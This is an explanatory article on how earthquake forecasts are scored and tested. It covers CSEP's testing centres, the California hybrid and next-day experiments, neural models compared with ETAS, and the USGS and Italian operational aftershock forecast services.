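When an earthquake occurs, the 0.2 forecast gains ln 2, or 0.69, over the 0.1 forecast because its rate is twice as high. It also loses 0.10 in every cell, with or without an earthquake, so raising the forecast everywhere does not always improve the score. If one earthquake occurs in ten such cells, the 0.1 forecast scores better by 0.31. If two occur, the 0.2 forecast scores better by 0.39. In the long run, the higher forecast scores better if the true rate is above 0.144 earthquakes per cell.

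Testers add up the scores of all the cells and compare the totals. The information gain of model B over model A, per earthquake, is

gain = (N_A − N_B)/N + average of ln(λ_B/λ_A)

N_A and N_B are the total numbers of earthquakes the two models forecast, N is the number that occurred, and the average is over the places where they occurred. With two earthquakes in the ten cells, the gain of the 0.2 forecast is (1 − 2)/2 + 0.69 = 0.19. Since e^0.19 is 1.21, the 0.2 forecast gave the outcome a probability 21% higher per earthquake. A t-test then shows whether the average gain is larger than chance variation between earthquakes could produce.

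Information gain ranks two models, but both could be bad. Testers therefore also check whether each forecast is consistent with what happened:

- For the number test, they add up the whole forecast and check whether the observed count falls inside the range that would contain 95% of outcomes if the forecast were right.
- For the spatial test, they scale the forecast to the observed count and use it as a lottery to place that many earthquakes on the map, 10,000 times over. They score each simulated catalogue, and the model fails if the real catalogue scores lower than about 95% of the simulated ones.
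- For the magnitude test, they do the same with the sizes of the earthquakes instead of their locations.

### From a Californian contest to testing centres

The Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) working group, formed in 2001, gave seismologists a standard set of past data and asked them to forecast earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or larger in California from 2006 to 2010, using only data from before 2006. The entries drew on evidence including past earthquakes, fault slip rates and satellite measurements of ground deformation. The winning model, HKJ, used only past earthquakes. Agnès Helmstetter, Yan Kagan and David Jackson built it by smoothing the locations of earthquakes of magnitude 2 and above since 1981 into a map, and it gives the same rate every day. Bayona (2023), on a poster about a later Californian experiment, still used HKJ as the benchmark because no other unchanging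 forecast had proved more informative in 15 years of prospective testing.

The testing collaboration CSEP took over RELM's task and extended it to other regions, according to *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009). By 2012 it was testing forecasts for California, Japan, New Zealand, Italy, two parts of the western Pacific and the whole globe, according to *Residual analysis methods for space--time point processes* (2012). The Italian experiment started on 1 August 2009, less than four months after the L'Aquila earthquake. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) reports that modellers sent eighteen forecasts for the next five and ten years to a testing centre at ETH Zurich.

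A five-year forecast can be submitted as a sealed table of numbers, but a next-day forecast depends on what happened the day before, so modellers have to submit a working program. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Californian testing centre handled these programs. Staff installed each program on a development machine and checked that it reproduced the modellers' own results. They then moved it to a second machine for weeks or months of stability tests, and finally to a third, which ran it automatically every day. Each forecast covered one day from midnight UTC and used only earthquakes from before that midnight. The modellers had no part in running the programs, and the model parameters stayed fixed.

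CSEP stores the forecasts themselves, so anyone can score them again with a better test. According to *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024), CSEP's methods differ in important ways from those other fields use to evaluate forecasts of counts, so more new tests are likely.

The system also had routine faults over its decade of operation. The centre permanently lost some forecasts when processing failed, especially from 2016 onwards. It replaced the first version of STEP, the former USGS model, with a Java version because of a software licence. University of Bristol researchers who audited the files found that a few days had two different forecasts from the same model. They compared these with the forecasts for neighbouring days and kept the newer one where neither was clearly right.

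### Combinations that won on past earthquakes

RELM left behind a collection of models with different strengths, and combining them was an obvious next step. In 2014 the New Zealand seismologist David Rhoades and colleagues built hybrids by multiplying the HKJ rate in each cell by a factor that depended on a second model:

λ_hybrid = λ_HKJ · exp(a + b [ln(1 + λ₂)]^c)

The hybrid's rate rises relative to HKJ's where the second model's rate λ₂ is high and falls where λ₂ is low. Rhoades and colleagues fitted a, b and c to the earthquakes of 2006 to 2010, 31 in the whole testing region and 22 in southern California. After they subtracted a penalty for the fitted parameters, most hybrids still scored better than HKJ, some significantly.

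They then submitted 16 hybrids to CSEP. Bayona, Savran, Rhoades and colleagues scored them on the 40 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or larger from 2011 to 2020 in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (2022). No hybrid was significantly better than HKJ, and the three that had looked most promising were worse.

| Second model | Its main evidence | Hybrid's gain over HKJ, 2006–2010 (fitted) | Hybrid's gain, 2011–2020 (prospective) | Second model alone, 2006–2010 | Second model alone, 2011–2020 |
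|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Plate motion, faults and ground deformation | about 0.25 | −0.42 | −0.70 | −1.62 |
| PI | Places where activity fluctuates strongly | about 0.25 | −0.71 | −0.31 | −3.38 |
| SHEN (southern California) | Ground deformation | about 0.5 | −0.68 | −0.53 | −0.29 |

A gain of −0.71 means that the hybrid gave the observed earthquakes about half the probability per earthquake that HKJ did. Bayona and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to fitting the hybrids on so few earthquakes. They also point to the decade's lack of large earthquakes on the major known faults, since such earthquakes would have favoured models built on faults and deformation. BIRD and PI also lost skill on their own, but SHEN improved on its own while its hybrid got worse, so weak component models cannot be the whole explanation. Multiplying models can also hurt a hybrid's score, because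 it lowers the rate in any cell where the second model's rate is low, and the score drops sharply if an earthquake then strikes there.

Results from GEAR1, a global hybrid model, support the view that the number of earthquakes was the main problem. GEAR1 combines data on past earthquakes and ground deformation, and its developers tuned the mixture on 1,085 earthquakes of magnitude 5.95 or larger. After 651 new ones, it still outperformed both components.

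The same test shows why passing a consistency test is only weak evidence that a model forecasts well. EBEL-C, a RELM model built on the average rate of past magnitude 5 earthquakes, was the only statewide model to pass the binary version of the spatial test at the usual 5% level, and HKJ failed it. Yet EBEL-C scored 2.95 lower than HKJ per earthquake, meaning it gave a probability about nineteen times lower. The consistency tests compare the real catalogue with catalogues simulated from the model itself. A vague model's own simulations score badly, so the real catalogue can also score badly and the model will still pass. HKJ made sharper forecasts, so it could fail more easily.

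### Rebuilding the tests for clustered earthquakes

Operational models exist because earthquakes cluster, but the traditional tests used a Poisson distribution, which assumes that earthquakes occur independently. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so if 53 earthquakes are expected in a region in a decade, the variance should also be 53. Bayona and colleagues counted Californian earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or larger in ten-year blocks from 1932 and found a variance of about 314. There were 83 earthquakes in the 1990s, 53 in the decade of the RELM experiment, and 40 from 2011 to 2020.

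Every model failed the number test when its range came from a Poisson distribution. The team then replaced it with a negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter for the variance, and a few models passed. Most still failed because their forecasts were far too high. The hybrids for southern California forecast 44 earthquakes in the decade, but only 13 occurred in one version of that region and 16 in the other.

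The spatial test had a similar weakness. On 28 December 2016, three earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 and 5.6 struck a single cell near Hawthorne, in south-western Nevada. HKJ scored about −20 for that cell, which corresponds to a forecast of roughly 0.002 earthquakes. The Poisson formula treats the earthquakes as independent and penalises the model for each one. Bayona and colleagues introduced a binary score that records only whether a cell had any earthquakes, which has probability 1 − e^(−λ). With this score, HKJ's result for the Hawthorne cell improved to about −6. In the worked example, the 0.1 forecast would score −2.35 whether one earthquake occurred or two.

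Only six of the 7,682 cells had more than one earthquake, but they made up 39% of HKJ's spatial score under the Poisson formula and 18% under the binary formula. Most models, including HKJ, still failed under the binary formula because earthquakes had struck where the models gave low rates, a fault that the unsuitable Poisson formula had exaggerated.

The binary score treats a cell with one aftershock the same as a cell with ten, so it cannot measure how well a model forecasts the number of aftershocks in a sequence. CSEP's newer tests avoid this problem by using the thousands of simulated catalogues that a model such as ETAS produces. The range of plausible counts comes from the simulations, so the testers don't have to assume a distribution.

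### Eleven years of next-day forecasts for California

The largest result from CSEP's frozen programs appears in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, which a team led by José Bayona of the University of Bristol published in *Nature Communications* in October 2026. Between August 2007 and August 2018, 27 models produced more than 50,000 next-day forecasts, and the team scored them against 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or larger.

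The public database that Serafini and colleagues released holds 25 models and counts 571 earthquakes over a period that starts a year later. Nine research groups from Italy, California, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Japan wrote the models, which fall into three families. The first consists mostly of versions of ETAS, which differ mainly in how they map the background rate, how they spread aftershocks around an earthquake and which earthquakes they were fitted to. The second contains alternatives to ETAS, including STEP, which combines the Reasenberg–Jones formula with a background map by using whichever rate is higher, and K3, which smooths past earthquakes in space, time and magnitude without using the Omori–Utsu or Gutenberg–Richter laws. The third contains ensembles, which are weighted combinations of the other models. Most models joined in October 2012, so only a handful were being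 tested when the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake struck just south of the Mexican border in April 2010.

Of the 27 models, about a quarter passed the test for the number of earthquakes, two thirds the test for their locations and 95% the test for their magnitudes.

The 95% is the least impressive of these figures. Nearly all the models use some form of the Gutenberg–Richter law, with similar values of b, so they pass or fail together. Bayona and colleagues had left the magnitude test out of their test of hybrids for this reason. The result for locations is stronger, because the models differ most in how they map the rates.

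Bayona's earlier poster, *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California*, reported preliminary results in which most models forecast too many earthquakes, especially in quiet periods. The models kept their initial parameters, some of which came from very old data, so they could not adjust if the rate of earthquakes later fell. The original ETAS entry, for example, was fitted to earthquakes from 1898 to 1984. The poster suggests that modellers may need to update the productivity parameters regularly, whereas the parameters that spread earthquakes over the map seem more stable. Hardebeck and colleagues' refit had also lowered the productivity values for Californian aftershocks.

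How much a failed number test matters to a user depends on the size of the error, and a long test can detect small errors. California had about 0.15 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or larger per day during the experiment. A model that forecast 20% too many every day would rarely fail on a single day, because zero or one earthquake would be consistent with its forecast. Over the whole period, it would forecast about 716 earthquakes, with a Poisson range of roughly 664 to 768. The 597 that happened are far below that range. But a 20% error would raise a probability of 1% only to 1.2%, which would change very few people's decisions. The failure of three quarters of the models on number may therefore matter less to users than it seems to. Forecasting too many earthquakes in quiet periods also does little harm to decisions at the time, because probabilities are then far below most thresholds, but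 it makes the probability gain look smaller when a sequence starts.

Newer models and models fitted to smaller earthquakes did best relative to the others, which is some evidence that forecasting improved during the decade. The advantage of fitting to smaller earthquakes is less certain than the ranking suggests. In *Supplementary material to "Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency"*, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues compare models fitted to earthquakes of magnitude 2 and above with their counterparts fitted to magnitude 3 and above. They call the gains statistically insignificant because the p-values are below 0.05, which would normally mean the gains are significant.

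The ranking also changes with the kind of activity. In Serafini and colleagues' comparison, STEP scored consistently better than the original ETAS model in the weeks after the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake, possibly because STEP adjusts its parameters for each cluster as aftershocks arrive, while that ETAS model kept the values from before 1985. Models without fixed formulas seem to do better during swarms. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2026) ran the newer fault-based model UCERF3-ETAS over the same years in *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts*. It improved on the older models in most periods, but not during swarms when compared with models that had a component without a fixed formula.

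Environmental News Network's *New Forecasting Research Could Help Millions Living in Earthquake-prone Regions*, which carried the university's announcement, called the study the strongest evidence yet that models can reliably describe the next day's earthquakes. That is fair for where earthquakes strike, but the frozen models were mostly unreliable at forecasting how many there would be. Refitting them more often would probably fix this.

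### Neural networks against ETAS

ETAS uses a few fixed formulas with about ten adjustable numbers. A neural point process replaces some or all of the formulas with a neural network that learns from the catalogue how past earthquakes affect the rate of future ones. Machine-learning researchers had published several such models with good results on earthquake data but had rarely compared them with a full ETAS model.

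Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, found serious faults in the standard comparison, which used earthquakes around Japan from 1990 to 2020. Its designers had removed November 2010 to December 2011 as an outlier, including the largest earthquake ever recorded in Japan. They had also split the record into month-long pieces and assigned them in turn to training and testing. This caused data leakage, because a network could train on the weeks just after a test period, when aftershocks can reveal that a large earthquake happened during that period.

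EarthquakeNPP replaces that test with Californian catalogues from 1971 to 2021, split chronologically, and includes a version of ETAS close to those that agencies run. Stockman and colleagues tested five neural models, and none outperformed ETAS overall. Some came close on the timing of earthquakes or did marginally better on particular catalogues, but ETAS beat all of them on location. Only two of the neural models, SMASH and DSTPP, could simulate catalogues fast enough for CSEP's daily consistency tests, which used 10,000 simulations of each day. A correct model should pass on about 95% of days.

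| Catalogue | Test | ETAS | SMASH | DSTPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Number | 95.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| California | Location | 92.0% | 68.6% | 88.6% |
| Southern California | Number | 92.6% | 69.6% | 27.4% |
| Southern California | Location | 88.3% | 51.1% | 6.1% |
| San Jacinto fault zone (dense network) | Number | 88.3% | 69.3% | 0.5% |
| San Jacinto fault zone (dense network) | Location | 86.6% | 84.5% | 30.9% |

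The networks did worst during large sequences, when forecasts matter most, and best in quiet periods, when ETAS assumes a constant background rate. Stockman and colleagues attribute much of the gap to what the networks lacked. Unlike ETAS, none of them used the magnitudes of past earthquakes. Some used only the last 20 earthquakes, and after a large earthquake 20 small aftershocks can occur within minutes. The developers had trained SMASH and DSTPP to generate the next earthquake, but the test required a whole day of earthquakes. The comparison therefore shows that those five designs fell short, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks in general.

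*Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows the benchmark's suggestions and feeds the rate calculated by ETAS into a neural network, which learns to correct it. The resulting model, Fusion, has the best timing scores on all five EarthquakeNPP catalogues when it can use the smallest earthquakes available. It does not consistently improve on the Gutenberg–Richter law for magnitudes, and it ignores location. In three test periods from the Italian sequence of 2016 and 2017, Fusion scored 55–58% of earthquakes higher than ETAS did, but it used earthquakes down to magnitude 1.2 or 1.3, while ETAS used only those of 3.0 and above. Fusion's advantage faded as Xiong and colleagues removed the small earthquakes. The detailed Italian catalogue dates from 2021, so forecasters in 2016 could not have used it.

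*Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhu, 2026) uses the kind of diffusion model that generates images. The model, QuakeGen, forecasts a map of aftershocks based on the earthquakes before a mainshock and in the first 1.6 hours after it. Zhu trained it on 2,046 sequences from 1990 to 2023 and tested it on 80 from 2024 and 2025. It forecast aftershock locations better than the Reasenberg–Jones model in the USGS system for every period from three hours to a month. After the magnitude 7.5 Noto earthquake in Japan in January 2024, QuakeGen's map followed the long, narrow rupture, while the Reasenberg–Jones map was a broad circle. In a harder comparison, with ETAS models tuned to two parts of southern California, its timing and location scores were slightly better or about equal. The USGS forecast includes no such map, so the public would need a new product to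 benefit from QuakeGen's main strength.

Zhu calls the 2024–2025 test strictly prospective, but it was pseudo-prospective because the paper dates from July 2026, after the earthquakes had happened. Zhu also used hindsight to select sequences, keeping only the largest earthquake within 100 kilometres and eight days and dropping every sequence with fewer than 100 aftershocks. A forecaster 1.6 hours after an earthquake cannot know whether a larger one will follow or whether the sequence will have that many aftershocks. The generic Californian values of 1989 probably had the same flaw.

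*Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) found no significant difference between a neural network and ETAS on weekly counts, under rules that the researchers fixed before the run. The two differed by 0.11% for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 and above and by 0.82% for 3.0 and above, and the 144 weeks of test data were too few to separate models that close. All of these neural results come from past earthquakes, and after what happened to the hybrids, an agency has good reason to want a prospective test before it replaces ETAS.

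### The earthquakes that a test rarely sees

If the information gain varies from one earthquake to the next with a standard deviation of 1, testers need about 400 earthquakes to be reasonably sure that an average gain of 0.1 is real. At its 2007 to 2018 rate, California has that many earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or larger in about seven years. Collecting 400 of magnitude 4.95 or larger would take a century at the last decade's rate of four a year.

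CSEP's results for larger earthquakes fit this arithmetic. In their supplement, Bayona and colleagues scored some models at magnitude 4.95 and above, on 7 earthquakes in one period and 6 in another. The gains over HKJ fluctuated widely at the start of each period. With b = 1, 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or larger imply about six of magnitude 5.95 or larger and fewer than one of magnitude 6.95 or larger. People want to know about these larger earthquakes, and the evidence for their probabilities is the Gutenberg–Richter law together with the test on smaller earthquakes. A single large earthquake can also dominate a long comparison. In *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025), the cumulative gain of one ETAS version over another often jumped when a major earthquake occurred, most notably the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake.

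The wait for results also means that the models tested can differ from those in service. CSEP made the last forecast in August 2018 and the full results appeared in October 2026, when the newest fits in the experiment were more than fourteen years old. An agency that updates its parameters, as recommended in the results, is running a model that CSEP has not tested in that form. Forecasters disagree about whether the agency should have to wait for a new test.

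The models in CSEP's tests forecast at midnight UTC, so if a magnitude 7 earthquake strikes at noon, that day's forecast does not account for it. With the generic Californian values, 53% of the first week's expected aftershocks would occur before the next forecast. The scores cover those twelve hours, but they use a forecast that no service would still be showing to the public. The tests therefore give no credit to a model that can quickly use data from the first aftershocks.

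CSEP ran the models to score them, and its design did not include users. Scores for a cell 11 kilometres long cannot show whether an emergency manager would have understood the forecast or acted differently because of it.

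## What the archives of the American and Italian forecast services show

CSEP's computers produced their forecasts at midnight, and no emergency manager relied on them. The agencies that run official services also store the forecasts they issue, so researchers can score what users received, including the effects of late data and hurried corrections. The United States and Italy both keep good records, but their services work differently. After an earthquake, the USGS forecasts its aftershocks for a year. Italy's National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology (INGV) issues a forecast for nearly the whole country every night, whether or not an earthquake has occurred.

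| | USGS domestic service | INGV service |
|---|---|---|
| New forecast | After an earthquake above a set magnitude, then on a schedule | Every midnight, and after any earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or larger |
| Area | A region around that earthquake | A grid of cells about 10 km across |
| Period | Day, week, month and year | Next seven days |
| Parameters adjust to the current sequence | Yes | No |
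| Archive | Public | Internal to INGV |

### Seventy-five forecasts in a year

The USGS has issued aftershock forecasts for California since 1989 and for the whole country since 2018, according to Mizrahi and colleagues. In an earlier product description, the USGS set the threshold for a forecast at magnitude 5 and the wait before the first forecast at 30 minutes or more. It has since shortened the wait to 20 minutes and lowered the threshold to magnitude 4 in the contiguous states.

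USGS (2021) published the full timetable. The server makes its first calculation 10 minutes after the earthquake and publishes it 10 minutes later. It uses generic values for the first four forecasts, which cover the first two hours, and then begins to adjust them to the sequence. Updates come daily for two weeks, every three days until day 28, and weekly until the last of the 75 forecasts on day 365.

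The adjustment changes only the productivity, the parameter a in the Reasenberg–Jones formula. USGS describes the method, which starts from a range of possible values of a. Each value gives an expected number of aftershocks, n, and a Poisson distribution around it. The forecast is the average of these distributions, weighted by the probability of each value:

P(N) = Σ Poisson(N; nᵢ) · P(aᵢ)

As aftershocks occur, the server multiplies P(aᵢ), the probability of each productivity value, by the likelihood of the observed aftershocks given that value, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the generic values leave the productivity uncertain by a factor of about three either way. If the forecast was one aftershock and two occur, the most probable productivity rises by a factor of about 1.6. If the forecast was 10 and 20 occur, it rises by a factor of about 1.95, because the larger sample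 carries more weight.

The server normally leaves b, c and p at their generic values because fitting several parameters to one sequence can give unstable results. An analyst can fit the decay parameters when a sequence fades unusually fast or slowly.

The generic values come from Page, van der Elst and colleagues (2016), in *Three ingredients for Improved global aftershock forecasts*, except in California. They found that average productivity varies between the world's tectonic regions by almost a factor of 10, so a forecast for Alaska that used Californian values could be badly wrong before the first update. They also corrected for the small aftershocks that networks miss early on. The correction uses a threshold that falls with time:

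Mc(t) = F·M − G − H·log₁₀(t)

M is the mainshock's magnitude, t is the time in days, and F, G and H depend on the seismic network. With the agency's worldwide values (0.5, 0.25 and 1), the threshold after a magnitude 7 earthquake is about 4.6 after an hour and 3.25 after a day. The server compares the forecast only with aftershocks above the threshold.

### Why the ranges came out too narrow

Each American forecast gives the chance of at least one aftershock above a certain size and a range for how many to expect. In retrospective tests that Mizrahi and colleagues summarise, the Reasenberg–Jones model forecast the chance of at least one aftershock fairly well. Its 95% ranges for the number of aftershocks failed because the model does not account for aftershocks of aftershocks.

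A calculation with the generic Californian values shows how this happens. For the week that starts one day after a magnitude 7 earthquake, they give about 175 aftershocks of magnitude 3 or larger. If the productivity were known exactly, the Poisson range would be roughly 150 to 200. The formula also gives a 28% chance of an aftershock of magnitude 6 or larger that week. If one strikes early in the week, the same formula adds nearly 60 aftershocks for a magnitude 6.0 and about 165 for a magnitude 6.5, and either would bring the total well above 200.

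The average can still be about right because Reasenberg and Jones fitted the formula to whole sequences, including the bursts. Most weeks therefore fall somewhat below the average, and a few fall far above it. The chance of at least one magnitude 5 aftershock, 93% in this example, barely depends on the bursts. Most bursts follow a large aftershock, so they add to the count after the first magnitude 5 has already happened.

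Averaging over *a* hides some of the problem at first, because the generic productivity is so uncertain that the first ranges are wide anyway. As the server refines its estimate of the sequence's productivity, the ranges shrink towards the Poisson width, and a large aftershock can then push the count far outside them.

ETAS gives wider ranges because its simulations include such bursts. The manual ETAS system that the USGS built for foreign earthquakes runs at least 10,000 simulations, each with a newly drawn set of parameters, so its ranges also reflect parameter uncertainty.

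### Nepal, Anchorage, Ridgecrest and Puerto Rico

USGS scientists had seen the problem in real sequences. Van der Elst, Field and colleagues (2018), in *What's new and what's next in aftershock forecasting*, used the 2015 Nepal sequence to show how the Reasenberg–Jones model fails after a large aftershock. Forecasters could correct the forecast only with an improvised manual fix.

After the magnitude 7.1 earthquake near Anchorage, Alaska, in November 2018, agency scientists compared the Reasenberg–Jones forecasts with the aftershocks that followed. Forecasts after one earthquake share much the same estimate of productivity, so they tend to be right or wrong together. A sound 95% range should miss one time in twenty, and one sequence is not enough to tell whether the misses are more frequent than that. Mizrahi and colleagues report that nobody has tested these forecasts comprehensively. The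 agency is unlikely to do so because it already knows the model's shortcomings. That is a sensible use of staff time, but it leaves most of the public forecasts unscored.

The Ridgecrest earthquakes of July 2019, a magnitude 6.4 in the Californian desert followed by a magnitude 7.1 the next day, strengthened the case for ETAS. Hardebeck, Michael and colleagues, in *Aftershock Forecasts Following the M6.4 and M7.1 Ridgecrest, California Earthquakes*, judged the formula's smooth decay too simple for the sequence. They planned to run ETAS on the same real-time catalogues to see whether it would have done better. Barall, Michael and Hardebeck (2019), in *The USGS Automatic Aftershock Forecasting System*, said a later version would include ETAS.

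Automatic Reasenberg–Jones forecasts began after a magnitude 5.0 earthquake off the south-west coast of Puerto Rico on 29 December 2019. The largest earthquake, a magnitude 6.4, struck on 7 January 2020. By 11 January the sequence was clearly producing many large aftershocks, so the USGS switched to ETAS forecasts for this sequence. The sequence had 12 aftershocks of magnitude 5 or larger in its first year.

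Van der Elst, Michael and Hardebeck (2021), in *A Prospective Evaluation of a Publicly Released ETAS Aftershock Forecast*, compared the published daily, weekly and monthly forecasts with what happened. The forecasts performed reasonably well, and Mizrahi and colleagues report that they continued to do well over three years. Prospective tests of publicly released forecasts are rare, but this one covered only one sequence, and the agency chose ETAS for it because it was already unusual.

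The evaluation also found that the model's parameters drifted. Van der Elst and colleagues suspect that the drift came partly from changes made to the seismic network and catalogue in response to the earthquake. New instruments detect more small earthquakes, for example, which can lead a model to overestimate how productive the sequence is. The researchers warn that such changes are likely to confound even the most sophisticated statistical models.

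### Does the automatic service now use ETAS?

The USGS public forecast service uses ETAS, and its automatic server probably does too for at least some earthquakes. USGS earlier wrote that its forecasts came only from the Reasenberg–Jones model, but its current description lists both models. This change alone is weak evidence about the automatic server, because analysts issued the Puerto Rico forecasts with separate software.

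In April 2025, *Evaluating the Forecasting Performance of U.S. Geological Survey Aftershock Forecasts* (Hardebeck and Schneider) described a prototype system that combined ETAS with the regular update schedule. A later paper by the same team, *User-Centered Evaluation of the Performance of U.S. Geological Survey Aftershock Forecasts* (Schneider, Barall and colleagues, 2025), lists similar components as options within the operational system. Neither paper gives a date for a switch or the share of forecasts that use each model. Users can find the model behind an individual forecast in its "Model Parameters" tab.

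ETAS dates from 1988, and the USGS was planning to adopt it by 2019. In the meantime the agency had to build a system that could run the simulations unattended, handle missing aftershocks and start from sensible values anywhere in the country, whereas the Reasenberg–Jones formula needs only a few lines of arithmetic.

### Testing the service's settings on simulated earthquakes

An agency that has chosen a model still has to choose how to run it. Schneider and colleagues tested three of these choices: whether to adjust parameters to the current sequence, whether to give the mainshock its own productivity, and how to correct for missing aftershocks. They simulated ten sequences for each mainshock magnitude (6, 7 and 8), produced forecasts under each combination of settings, and scored them.

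They scored the whole probability distribution, whereas the traditional CSEP tests used only the expected number. Their main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, which weather forecasters also use. For each count k, the score squares the difference between the forecast probability of k or fewer earthquakes and the outcome, which is 1 if k or fewer occurred and 0 otherwise. It then adds up these squares, so lower scores are better.

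Suppose a forecast gives a 60% chance of no aftershocks, 30% of one and 10% of two. The cumulative probabilities are 0.6, 0.9 and 1. If none occurs, the score is 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.17. If one occurs, it is 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.37, and if two occur, it is 0.6² + 0.9² = 1.17. The penalty grows as the actual count moves away from the counts the forecast rated most likely.

Forecasts that adjusted to the sequence were more accurate and had narrower ranges than forecasts that kept the generic values. When they were too low, though, they tended to be off by more. Giving the mainshock its own productivity value improved accuracy slightly.

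Schneider and colleagues note that these errors matter differently to different users. Search and rescue teams may want forecasts that are rarely too low, while engineers waiting for aftershocks to die down before inspecting buildings may prefer forecasts that are rarely too high. Based on these results, adjusting forecasts to the sequence would help the engineers more clearly than the rescuers.

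The results are preliminary, and the simulations favoured some settings. Each simulated mainshock had its own productivity, which gave an advantage to forecasts that also used mainshock-specific productivity. The simulated catalogues had no missing aftershocks, so they could not show which correction for missing data works best. They also left out the changes in detection that caused trouble in Puerto Rico. The team plans to repeat the exercise on real sequences, including Ridgecrest and the 2020 earthquake at Magna, Utah, and to compare the alternatives with the published USGS forecasts.

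### UCERF3-ETAS: a richer model that takes hours

UCERF3-ETAS, which covers only California, adds a map of known faults to ETAS. It also includes elastic rebound, the idea that a fault becomes less likely to rupture just after a large earthquake and more likely as strain builds up again. It can therefore estimate the chance that a sequence will trigger a rupture on a particular fault, which the automatic service cannot do.

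The calculation takes a high-performance computer several hours, so the USGS runs it on demand. The first simulations were running within 33 minutes of the magnitude 6.4 earthquake at Ridgecrest, according to *Operational earthquake forecasting during the 2019 Ridgecrest, California, earthquake sequence* (2020). With the generic Californian values, about 6% of the first week's expected aftershocks occur in the first 20 minutes and about 41% in the first six hours. A fault-based forecast that took six hours would therefore miss much of the most dangerous period. The agency has mostly used fault-based forecasts to add to the discussion around its simpler ones.

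The 2019 Ridgecrest earthquakes also showed how much a forecast can depend on the way the model represents the rupture. The Garlock fault, one of the largest in southern California, lies just south of the 2019 ruptures. *Aftershock and Foreshock Probabilities in California*, Page's presentation to the state's earthquake prediction council, reports that the first forecast treated the magnitude 7.1 earthquake as a single point and gave a 0.65% chance of triggering the Garlock fault. When the modellers represented the rupture as a long surface, the chance rose to between 1.7% and 5.1%, depending on how far south they drew its end. A user with a threshold of 1% would have acted on the revised forecast but not on the first one. The shape of the rupture is uncertain in the first hours, when the model has to run.

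*Improvements to the Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast ETAS Model (UCERF3‐ETAS)* (2021) describes two later changes. The model can now give earthquakes away from known faults an extended rupture surface, and its aftershock productivity varies randomly from one earthquake to the next. On-demand use still has other limits. For example, the Statewide California Earthquake Center's report on a magnitude 4.3 earthquake, *4.34, 12 km WNW of Calipatria, CA* (2025), gives probabilities that the model had not updated with any of the observed aftershocks.

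The model's main assumption, that large earthquakes are more likely on major faults than the Gutenberg–Richter law predicts, is also open to question. It implies that a small earthquake near such a fault raises the chance of a large one more than it otherwise would. Page reports that in instrumental records, earthquakes near major faults are not larger on average, do not have more aftershocks and are no more likely to precede a larger earthquake. However, several large earthquakes began on minor faults and spread to major ones, including Denali in Alaska in 2002 and the Turkish earthquakes of 2023. Large earthquakes are too rare for the record to rule out the effect.

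### Ten years of fault-based forecasts, and the trouble with swarms

Nobody had run UCERF3-ETAS every day, so Serafini, Werner and colleagues (2025) reconstructed a decade of its forecasts in *Evaluation of 10 Years of UCERF3-ETAS Next-day Forecasts*. They generated 100,000 simulated catalogues for each day from August 2008 to August 2018, roughly 370 million in all. They compared these with more than 15,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or larger, many times the number in CSEP's own comparison.

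The daily numbers of earthquakes mostly agreed with the forecasts, including during the El Mayor–Cucapah sequence of 2010. The forecasts failed most clearly during a swarm that began in 2014 near Sheldon, in north-western Nevada. Serafini and colleagues found that swarms were also when UCERF3-ETAS lost its advantage over CSEP models that had a component without a fixed formula.

A swarm is a cluster with no dominant earthquake. Fluids moving through rock or slow slip on a fault may drive it, and these processes continue regardless of how large the earthquakes so far have been. In ETAS, a high rate can come only from past earthquakes or a constant background. Because the model calculates few aftershocks from each small earthquake, it forecasts too few earthquakes during a swarm. A model that smooths recent activity does not depend on magnitudes in this way, so it can follow the rise in the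 rate.

The comparison gives UCERF3-ETAS an advantage, because the model was published in 2017 and tested pseudo-prospectively, while CSEP tested the other models prospectively. The daily totals also mostly test its ETAS component. Magnitude 2.5 earthquakes are plentiful, but they provide little evidence of whether including faults improves forecasts of magnitude 7 earthquakes.

The USGS uses other methods for swarms. It has used ETAS with a background rate that changes over time and, in parts of southern California, records of how long earlier swarms lasted. Page gives a 15% chance that a swarm in the Salton Trough will end on any given day, which makes the average duration about seven days. At that rate, about a third of swarms would still be active after a week.

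The results are very uncertain. During the 2016 Salton Sea swarm, scientists' estimates of the chance of a magnitude 7 or larger earthquake in the next week ranged from 0.03%, only about twice the normal chance, to 1%. A measure that costs 0.1% of the loss it prevents would be worth taking at 1% but not at 0.03%. For this swarm, a narrower range would have helped users more than a small improvement in the daily scores.

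### Italy's three models

After the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009 and again during the Emilia sequence of 2012, INGV scientists gave the Civil Protection Department regular forecasts from two ETAS models. The two models sometimes gave slightly different results. According to Mizrahi and colleagues, this was one reason INGV combined several models in the service it started in 2013.

The system calculates each cell's chance of an earthquake of magnitude 4 or larger, and of magnitude 5.5 or larger, over the next seven days. It also gives the chance of three levels of shaking. INGV leaves out Sardinia, which has too few recorded earthquakes to calibrate the models, and volcanic areas such as Etna, where moving magma causes many earthquakes. Officials use the forecasts, but INGV does not publish them, mainly because of unresolved legal questions.

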